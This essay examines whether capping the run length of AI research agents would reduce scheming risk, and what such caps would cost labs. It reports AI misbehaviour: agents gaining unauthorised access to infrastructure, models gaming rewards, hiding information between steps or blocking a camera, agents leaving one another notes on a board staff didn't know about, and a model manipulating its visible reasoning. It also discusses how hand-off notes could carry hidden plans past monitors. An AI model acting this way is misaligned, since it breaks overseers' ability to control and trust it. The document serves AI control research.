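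A cap on the reward span would apply during training, when the lab would score each action only on what happens within, say, an hour. This would give the agent less reason to plan far ahead, without limiting how long it works or what notes it keeps. The reward span can be much longer than any one agent's run. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to work together toward objectives. If the reward depends on what the whole group achieves, training could score a helper's five minutes of work on a result that arrives days later.

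### Hard cases

Suppose a lab considers four rules for agents in use: at most one hour of clock time, at most 500 tool calls, at most one day of human work, or no carried-over state. The table applies each rule separately to five ways of working.

| What the agents do | One hour | 500 tool calls | One day of human work | Nothing carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a training job, waits nine hours and reads the result, acting for ten minutes in all | Stops it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
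| An agent works on a month-long project, with a reset every hour, and reads its own notes | Allows it | Probably allows it | Stops it only if the whole project counts as the job | Stops it |
| An agent works for 24 hours, compacting its history whenever its context window fills | Stops it | Probably stops it | Depends on the job | Stops it only if the summaries count |
| A lead agent spends a week handing half-hour tasks to helpers | Stops the lead but not the helpers | May stop the lead | Stops it only if the whole project counts as the job | Stops it only if messages between agents count |
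| A new agent starts each night, checks the day's results and keeps no notes | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The nine-hour wait shows how a clock cap can interrupt work without preventing much planning. The lab could get around the problem by having one agent start the training job and a timer start a second agent when the job finishes. But the second agent would need to know what the experiment was for, so either the first agent leaves a note or the researcher writes a new brief.

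The nightly agent passes every test, and it is in fact a short-run agent if it only reads results and reports to a person. But if it can also edit the script that the next night's agent will follow, it can leave instructions there, even without a notes file.

Many systems use a lead agent. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how the coding company Cursor splits its agents into planners, which break a goal into smaller tasks, and workers, which carry them out. A limit on each agent would barely affect the workers, and if the lab reset the planners, new ones could continue from the task list. Such a limit also does little about behaviour that emerges from the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into unwanted results across many.

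### Notes and compaction

Developers have been resetting agents and using files to pass on their work for some time, because most large projects don't fit in one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, who each start with no memory of the previous shift.

Its solution uses two kinds of agent. An initializer runs once and turns a request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a startup script and a code repository that records every change. Coding agents then work in separate sessions, and each leaves the project in a clear state for the next. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, adds in its notes on a talk about the method that every coding session begins by finding the working directory and reading the progress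 file. The feature list also records which features pass their tests, and Anthropic's team kept it in a structured data format because its models were less likely to overwrite structured data than ordinary text.

Without such files, agents left features unfinished, duplicated work or declared the project complete too early, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. In guidance on scientific work, Anthropic calls the progress file the agent's "portable long-term memory" and stresses that it should list failed approaches, since later sessions will otherwise try them again. In Anthropic's example, the file records which method of solving an equation failed, why, and what replaced it.

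Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a programmer can build a working system of this kind in an evening with a short script and a data file. A cap on clock time that ignores files carried over between runs would therefore be easy to get around, because a script can restart the agent every hour.

Resets have even improved some agents' work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic added resets to the harness. Anthropic cites this as a workaround that can become outdated as models improve. If newer models work well without resets, compulsory resets could burden a lab more than the experience of 2025 suggests.

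Compaction keeps a run going without a reset. In earlier systems, the harness wrote a summary that the model was not trained to use. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, says agents lost coherence on very long tasks as a result. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows and millions of tokens in one task. According to Vaughan, the model's summaries record design decisions, known bugs and remaining steps.

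A cap of one context window would have to count each compaction as the start of a new run, or it would never take effect. To teach a model to work across several windows, a lab presumably has to reward it for tasks that fill several windows, so the reward span is probably longer than one window. If the reward depends only on the final result, training favours compaction summaries that help the model continue, whether or not a person could follow them.

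### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

In February 2026 Anthropic published a project that used resets and notes on a much larger scale. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no lead agent and could not message one another. Each claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and removed the file. The harness then started a new session in a fresh environment, with no memory of the previous session.

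Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, for just under $20,000. That is about $10 and 50 lines of finished code per session. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. Some sessions may have been much longer, but a one-day cap on each session would probably have changed little. A one-hour cap might have required smaller tasks.

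The new sessions depended on what earlier ones had left behind. Carlini told the agents to keep extensive progress files, because a new agent on a large project spends a lot of time getting oriented. He put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback that let an agent work out what to do without him.

The method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler, GCC, and only a random selection of files with the new one. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files, but a person had to find a clever way to split the work first.

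Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fix several of the compiler's faults despite trying hard. He thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The project didn't compare these agents with others that had longer sessions, so it can't show whether the resets contributed to these problems.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In a larger example, from August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

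The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that divides a proof into "cards". Each card holds one statement and, eventually, its proof. A shared graph links each card to the cards it depends on. An agent could use the graph to find an unproved statement that was ready to be worked on, without knowing the project's history.

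If "dozens" means 24 to 99 agents, they spent an average of 13 to 53 minutes of agent time on each theorem. An hour would have been enough for many of the cards, though some took longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes one agent's report of a step that the team had expected to take weeks. It took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof from the previous Friday already contained the hard part. A rule that deleted old work would have removed that advantage.

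In November Anthropic published a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that shared a database and a code repository. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as in the first run. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives the model's standard price as $40 per million output tokens, so the output alone would cost a customer roughly $80,000.

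In its first ten minutes, the lead agent set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work, according to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Helpers later created and claimed their own subtasks without waiting for the lead. About 750 of them proved the hardest part after splitting it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. One agent had earlier given that part less than a 1% chance of completion.

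The second run used many more agents and took about a ninth of the time, but the two runs are not a fair test of team size because the second team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, and 47 lemmas from the first run to start with. A cap on a whole project's clock time might still lead a lab to run more agents at once, with little reduction in the total work they do.

Both runs also had an advantage that most research lacks, because Lean can check a proof without anyone knowing who wrote it or why. An agent can therefore safely build on another agent's work. An agent that inherits the finding that a model scores one point higher when it trains on the hardest examples last needs fuller notes, which cover how many times the experiment ran, what else changed, and which results the previous agent threw away.

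### Allowing notes or deleting them

If a cap stops agents every hour but lets them keep their notes, code and task lists, labs would probably lose fairly little on work that divides easily into short tasks. But an agent with a hidden aim could use the same files to pursue it for months.

If the lab deletes the files, it leaves far fewer places to store a plan, but also far fewer to store the knowledge that makes long projects possible. Even the first Fermat run, with its shared graph, wasted effort because agents proved each card in isolation. By Claude's count, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeated another file's statement word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. Agents without the graph would presumably have duplicated much more, and the early attempts suggest they might not have finished.

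Deleting the notes would not be enough either, because an agent can leave a message in a code comment, a test or the record of changes. A complete ban on passing information between runs would have to remove the code as well, so the next run would start with only what a person wrote in its brief. A month-long project would then move no faster than that person could check the work and pass it on.

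A lab could compromise by keeping only work that passes an automatic check. The early Fermat attempts failed but left usable mathematics that made up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. A lab could also limit the length of the notes. Cursor's agents record surprising findings in a "field guide" with a fixed number of lines, which every new agent receives at startup. A 200-line file could hold a hidden instruction as well as a list of failed experiments, but a person can read it in a few minutes.

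The best reply to the dilemma is that notes people can read are safer than a long conversation nobody reads. If an agent has to write its plan into a file every hour, a person or a separate AI can inspect the file, delete anything the task doesn't need and decide whether the next run should start. In the second Fermat run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Similar systems could read hand-off notes.

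How much it helps to read the agents' notes between runs depends on whether readers would recognise a suspicious one. Each new copy of the model has the goals that training gave it, so a note might only need to record how far a plan has got. A list of unmonitored machines could look like ordinary maintenance. Honest notes can be hard to follow too. Anthropic removed the agents' notes from the published Fermat proof because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. There may also be too many notes to read, since the compiler project averaged about 140 sessions a day. Checks between runs would make a long hidden plan harder to carry out but couldn't rule one out.

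### Shortening the reward instead of the run

A lab could also leave runs and notes unchanged and shorten only the period over which training rewards an agent for the results of its actions. Google DeepMind's *MONA* does this by replacing later rewards with an overseer's approval.

One of its experiments involved a language model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In a made-up example, the code passes strict tests 60% of the time and lax tests every time. Ordinary training rewards the choice of tests according to whether the code later passes, so lax tests earn 1 on average and strict tests 0.6, and the model learns to write lax tests. Under *MONA*, an overseer rates the tests before the model writes any code. If the overseer gives strict tests 0.9 and lax tests 0.2, the model learns to write strict ones. In the actual experiment, ordinary training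 did lead to tests that were too easy, and *MONA* avoided this.

In a second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training could reward it for hiding information in the text of the first step for use in the second. Under *MONA*, hiding information earns no extra reward for the first step, so training gives the model no reason to do it. The same logic would apply when an agent hands off notes to its next session, if the lab treats each session as a separate step.

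The third experiment used a simple simulated world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and push in more than one. With *MONA*, it pushed in one box as intended. All three settings are small, and the two with language models have only two steps. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but not how well it would train an agent to do a week of research.

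The main drawback is that the agent's foresight depends on the overseer's. Suppose an agent reorders the training data in a way the overseer considers pointless, and the final model turns out much better. Ordinary training would reinforce the decision, but *MONA* would not. The overseer could learn from the result and approve similar steps in future. But if approval followed final results closely, training would again reward plans that work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. A person or another AI also has to rate every step, which is harder for an unfamiliar experiment than for a set of tests.

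An agent trained this way could still wait nine hours for a training job, compact its history or lead a thousand helpers. The lab would lose no working time to resets, but its agents might be worse at long projects.

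## Limits the labs have already accepted

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own AI research for safety reasons. The limits they described give some idea of how much delay and expense a lab will accept, though none was a cap on run length.

### Six interruptions to research

In July OpenAI found that its agents had gained unauthorised access to its research infrastructure and to outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during outside security tests.

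Most of the restrictions applied to training. A lab first pretrains a model on a huge amount of text, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on tasks. Each task has an environment, which consists of the files and tools the model can use and the rule for scoring the model's work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of the measures below.

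| Restriction | Trigger | Duration | Stated cost | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the service that runs code during training | The July incident | From July 20, temporarily | A sharp fall in reinforcement learning | The service, with more restrictions |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The incident, and early evidence about a model called Astra | Two weeks | No separate figure | Smaller runs, but not the largest planned one |
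| OpenAI confines Astra to more secure environments | Signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | From August 7, with no end date | 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class work within a week | Each piece of work once it meets the new standard |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | More flawed environments than staff could fix | About a month from April | None given | Environments that passed a new review |
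| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | The incidents in outside tests | Several weeks | None given | Most of them by August 31 |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model | No incident; a wish for better security and alignment | At least six weeks from November | "Very substantial" | Due to start in January 2027 |

OpenAI quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided case by case which other work could safely resume. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that product work and research outside the restrictions continued throughout, and describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety.

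OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give an amount. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delay to research, which could easily have cost more.

In September OpenAI published figures on the delay. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards. After the extra restrictions of August 7, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

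These percentages imply that the other models were already using almost three times as much computing power as Astra. If Astra had 100 processors before the change, the others had about 293. A week later Astra had 41 and the others 343, so the total fell about 2%, from 393 to 384.

The new limits on Astra therefore reduced OpenAI's research computing very little. They may still have slowed its research a good deal, because an experiment on an older model can be a poor substitute for one on the newest. The comparison also starts after the July shutdown, when reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply. If a cap covered only the strongest model, researchers would probably respond similarly, by giving their long jobs to a weaker one.

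Anthropic imposed some of its restrictions before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze its training environments and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That spring it also stopped developing most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to product work.

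The pretraining delay is the longest of the restrictions with a definite length. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

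Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that its new products still came out in November. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something.

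Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and six weeks about 12%. A lab that accepts delays of that size might also accept a permanent rule that slowed its research by a few percent. But the pauses covered only some of the work, and the labs could end them when they were satisfied, while a cap would apply every day, to ordinary coding as well as to the riskiest training.

### Monitoring instead of stopping

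The labs have also accepted some permanent restrictions. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by an internal agent before it runs, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000.

That comes to roughly 21,000 blocked actions in the month. If all the decisions came from the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, each agent averaged about 45 actions an hour and one blocked action every 1,050 hours. Over those 1,050 hours, a one-hour cap would reset a continuously working agent more than 1,000 times. Most turns end well within an hour, so in practice a cap would interrupt agents far less often, but it would interrupt nearly all of the long turns.

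Checking actions also takes time. If each check took two seconds, an agent would spend 90 seconds of every hour waiting, or 2.5% of its time. Unlike a reset, the wait doesn't require anyone to write a new brief, and the agent keeps everything it has learned.

A low rate of blocked actions doesn't prove that the agents are safe, because the monitor can miss things. Anthropic's second system reviews agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see only about 50 of the most serious cases. An hourly cap with a human check at each reset would take far more staff time.

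Anthropic goes further in its test environments. When a classifier detects a model trying to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. So Anthropic cuts some runs short because of what the model did, not how long it had been working.

OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Since August 7 it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. Small detectors read the model's internal activity as it generates each token and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing used by the work it covers. For a researcher whose agents used $600 of Astra a day, that would add $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 working days.

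OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection. A one-hour cap would stop the agent by then even if the system had detected nothing, but it would also stop every harmless run that reached an hour.

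Monitoring mostly uses the labs' computing power. A cap would take up more of their researchers' attention, which is already scarce when one person directs a dozen agents. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety research also used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research in a sample week in July. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counts work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally.

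### New models and long runs

Anthropic now also waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that the model can still do safety and security work during that time, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. A cap on run length can delay work on every long run, rather than once per model as this wait does.

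Neither company's account of its safeguards includes a limit on how long an internal agent may run. In its August post, OpenAI says it monitors "long-running sessions", which suggests that it allows them. Either company could have an unpublished limit, and Google has disclosed too little about its researchers' agents to establish whether it has one.

OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its staff can use either, according to Johnston and colleagues' study of Codex. The closest practice to a cap on tokens per run would be a daily token budget, and OpenAI's staff don't have one, so even a generous cap would be a new kind of rule for them. The study's data end in June, before the incident, but the August restrictions on Astra cover where the model can run and who watches it, not how much researchers can use it.

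### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause its AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less", because it would change which company leads without creating a wider process for deciding what to do.

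The same reasoning would discourage a lab from adopting a burdensome cap by itself. Rivals would struggle to verify a joint cap from outside because they would need to see each other's internal logs. But an evaluator working inside a lab could compare the start and end times of the lab's runs, which is simpler than judging whether its research is safe.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have since used the same language. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls "pacing" a milder term and notes that neither company is stopping.

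In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

In November, Amodei proposed requiring any lab that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is voluntarily testing the idea with a 14-day wait.

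If a lab produces such a model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep its best model off that work for between a third and half of the time. This could be a heavy restriction, but researchers could still run the previous model for as many hours at a stretch as they wanted. The wait therefore wouldn't reduce the risks of long runs by models already in use.

Amodei's plan would also require labs to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI, that AI has great benefits, and that labs can build it safely.

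### Objections to the proposals

Some critics think the plan would mainly help the companies that already lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the large labs would write the rules and keep others out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce them. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but that only partly addresses Le Pogam's objection, because a small company would face the rules as soon as it caught up.

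Trump had already rejected new rules in September and dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued then that AI companies would pace themselves safely. If they are right, a legal limit is unnecessary. But a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, which is why Anthropic wanted its rivals to slow down too.

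Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk reports and outside testing but doubts they would constrain companies, which could easily write reports that met the requirements and revealed little.

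Tech Trenches similarly complains that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The line between safety and capability research is blurry, since an agent that makes training more reliable helps with both. A cap on clock time with no exemptions would at least avoid this problem.

### Why the labs monitor long runs

The labs may prefer monitoring because caps would hurt their research too much, or because they think caps would do little to protect them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains the choice in its posts about the summer's safeguards, so the evidence for either reason is indirect.

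Both companies clearly care about how much safety measures slow them down. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that such measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Yet both accepted expensive delays when they thought the risk was high enough. Few people would notice a loose cap that let agents run for 24 hours and keep their notes, since the median OpenAI employee using Codex one day in June ran agents for only 2.5 hours in total. The fear of slowing down is therefore a poor explanation for why the companies have no loose cap, though it could well explain why they have no strict one that deletes notes every hour.

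The incidents suggest that a loose cap wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic attributes its incidents to badly configured tests, to models explaining away evidence that they had reached the real internet, and to the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. A model that breaks rules to complete its current task doesn't need a long-term plan, so a daily reset wouldn't remove the motive. Forlini reports that the agents in OpenAI's incident had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about. A cap on clock time wouldn't have removed those notes, and a rule against carrying notes over would have worked only if it had covered that board.

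But the labs may never have considered caps. They were responding to misbehaviour they had seen, while the case for short episodes is mainly about scheming, which a lab might not see until late. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that they judged caps ineffective.

Their preference could change if monitoring gets worse. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Kahn explains that Astra can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes completes complex tasks without writing any. A cap on run length works whether or not anyone can follow the model's reasoning, so it would lose less of its value than a monitor that depends on that reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on AI progress, and he proposes slowing the scaling of models in response.

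## What a cap would cost

Someone who learns that AI writes most of a lab's code may conclude that a cap on run length would cripple the lab's research. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. Agents write most of the lab's code.
2. The lab gets far more useful work done because of them.
3. Much of that gain comes from runs longer than the cap.
4. Researchers can't cheaply split that work into shorter runs.
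5. Nothing else makes up for what the cap takes away.

If any of the last four is false, a cap could be cheap even at a lab where nobody types code any more.

There is strong evidence that agents write most of the code, but weaker evidence for a large gain. The median respondent in Anthropic's March poll put uplift at 4, but 2 to 2.5 is more likely for the middle of the year. Gains in code also shrink on the way to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of the AI tools they used. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but published only 30% more releases. Research labs don't measure their progress in releases, so the exact ratio won't carry over, but they have similar bottlenecks in review and testing.

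The evidence for the claims about long runs and splitting is only indirect. No lab has published a breakdown of its useful work by run length, or a test of how forcing agents to stop early affects its research.

### A model of the loss

A simple formula shows how much depends on those two claims:

uplift under a cap = 1 + (g − 1)(1 − f(1 − r))

Here g is the current uplift, f is the share of the gain that comes from runs longer than the cap, and r is the fraction of that share researchers recover by splitting the runs. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the gain is g − 1. The cap removes a fraction f(1 − r) of that gain.

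Suppose g is 4, half of the gain comes from long runs, and splitting recovers 70% of that half. The cap then removes 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of the gain, and uplift falls from 4 to 3.55. If 80% of the gain comes from long runs and splitting recovers only 20% of it, the cap removes 64% of the gain and uplift falls to 2.08. The table also shows both cases for a starting uplift of 2.5.

| | Starting from 4 | Starting from 2.5 |
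|---|---|---|
| Mild case: f = 0.5, r = 0.7 | 3.55 | 2.28 |
| Severe case: f = 0.8, r = 0.2 | 2.08 | 1.54 |

These cases are only illustrative, because nobody has measured f or r at a lab. By Greenblatt's rule for turning uplift into research pace, a lab that starts at 2.5 would slow down by about 5% in the mild case and 23% in the severe one.

Both f and r depend on the cap. A 24-hour cap affects few runs, so f is small, while a five-minute cap affects many. A cap that lets agents keep their notes allows a higher r than one that deletes them. r can even exceed 1 if several short runs do better than one long run.

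### How much of the gain comes from long runs

The GitHub data give a rough first estimate of f. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. The total rose to 140% with interactive agents, which work while a developer watches, and to 180% with autonomous agents, which work through a task unattended. If interactive agents always stopped before the cap and autonomous agents always ran past it, long runs would account for 40 of the 180 percentage points, or 22% of the gain in commits.

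Neither assumption is quite right. An autonomous agent may finish in ten minutes, and an interactive one may run for two hours. The study covers developers generally, and the labs' researchers give their agents bigger jobs than most developers do. Still, 0.2 is a more defensible first guess than 0.8, and it fits the labs' own usage data, in which most turns are short. The value could be much higher for the minority of researchers who use agents most heavily, and they may matter more than most to a lab's progress.

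Agents given a fixed amount of time for research tasks often don't need all of it. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), Codex had an average of 60 minutes for each of seven machine-learning tasks on a single graphics card, and used about half. On the longer projects in *ResearchGym* (2026), most of the improvement came early and results typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, agents spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones they had already run. *ResearchGym* appeared in February, so newer models may keep improving their results for longer.

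*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on open research problems from 15 papers. An agent was no more likely to do well on the problems it worked on longer. This is weak evidence about caps, since an agent may run longer because the problem is harder, and stopping it early could have made the result worse.

Some of the time in long runs adds nothing. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents and scored the code at each step with tests the agents couldn't see. With one model, the agent typically issued 18 more commands after the code had passed the agent's own tests. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, the agent submitted the code it already had in at least 80% of those runs.

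In a repeat of the experiment, a rule that stopped a run once the same code had passed twice cut costs by 23% and reduced the share of tasks solved by one percentage point. The sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points. A cap differs from this rule because it stops an agent when time runs out, even if there is no sign that the work is finished.

### What splitting loses

How much a fixed limit hurts results depends on what the agent was doing when it stopped. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) first limited the model Kimi K3 to 60 turns (single steps by the agent) on some software repairs, which cut off 112 runs. Doubling the limit let 108 of those runs finish. *Codoku* (2026) tested agents on programming puzzles, and many failed runs ended at a limit with the agent still working. But doubling the limits on time, cost and requests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let it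 solve only eight more of 54 cases.

The repairs needed a little more time, while most of the puzzles needed an idea that the agent didn't have. A cap that discards unfinished work wastes almost the whole run if the researcher's agent is one edit away from a working data loader, but it helps her if the agent has spent the last hour repeating failed attempts.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between one long run and several short ones. Agents wrote programs to control simulated robots. Each agent had either one full session, usually an hour, or three fresh attempts, each a third as long, from which the experimenters kept the best program.

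How much a full session helped depended on how long a model took to get its first success. GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded within a short attempt, so the full session improved its score by only 2.9 percentage points. The other four models usually needed longer, so it improved their scores by between 14.5 and 31.9 points. On the hardest tasks, where the full session lasted two hours, Kimi K3 submitted a program in 68% of full sessions but in only 10% of 40-minute attempts.

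So a cap of one length could barely reduce what agents accomplish, while a cap half as long could reduce it greatly. A lab would need to know how long its agents usually take to get something working, and set the cap comfortably above that. The short attempts in the robot study started from nothing, so they tested the strictest kind of cap. A lab that let each agent continue from the previous one's files would lose less.

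How much less depends partly on what the files contain. Wang and colleagues also let agents save code and written lessons for later tasks. On the hardest tasks, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 30% to 52%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 47% to 42% with its own saved material, but rose to 61% with material saved by another model. Some agents also saved mistakes, which later runs repeated.

Deleting the files matters less when each run is longer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a series of related research tasks and either kept or reset what the model had learned between tasks. With 15 minutes per task, keeping it clearly improved the final results. The advantage shrank at 30 minutes and again at 60, probably because a fresh agent had time to rediscover what it needed. The experiment had only three repetitions at each length, but it suggests that a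 lab that wants to delete notes should allow longer runs.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports the test closest to a lab's own work. Agents had 24 hours for each of a set of machine-learning competitions. One agent worked in a single session. In other versions, the harness ran a series of sessions of up to six hours each, and each session left a written account of its solution for the next.

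The single session won medals significantly more often in the statistical sense, but its average rank against the human competitors did not differ significantly from that of two of the three versions that passed on their accounts. The single session also took more than one turn, because the harness prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped.

Competitions have a numerical score and a clear goal, which help a new agent pick up where the last one stopped. The researcher's question about hard examples has neither, so splitting it between agents would probably lose more. Allowing for that, an r of 0.7 seems a fair or even cautious guess for a six-hour cap that keeps the agent's notes. An r of 0.2 would fit a 20-minute cap that deletes them, at least for jobs that take an agent half an hour to get working.

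### Why unbroken chains save time

These experiments measured what agents achieve when they stop early. If a person has to check the work at each stop, a cap also takes up that person's time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides an economic model of this cost.

In the model, a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, which they call a chain, and then the person checks only the final output. If the check takes time t and the AI completes the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

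t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the AI starts the chain again whenever it fails. A longer chain fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

Suppose a job has five steps and each check takes five minutes. The table gives the expected checking time if the person checks only the end and if they check every step.

| AI's reliability on each step | Check only the end | Check every step |
|---|---|---|
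| 60% | 64 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

At 60%, a sensible researcher would already stop the agent along the way, so a cap would change little for her. At 90%, the same cap would more than triple her checking time.

The position of a stop can matter more than the number of stops. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

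| | Time by hand | Time to check | AI's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
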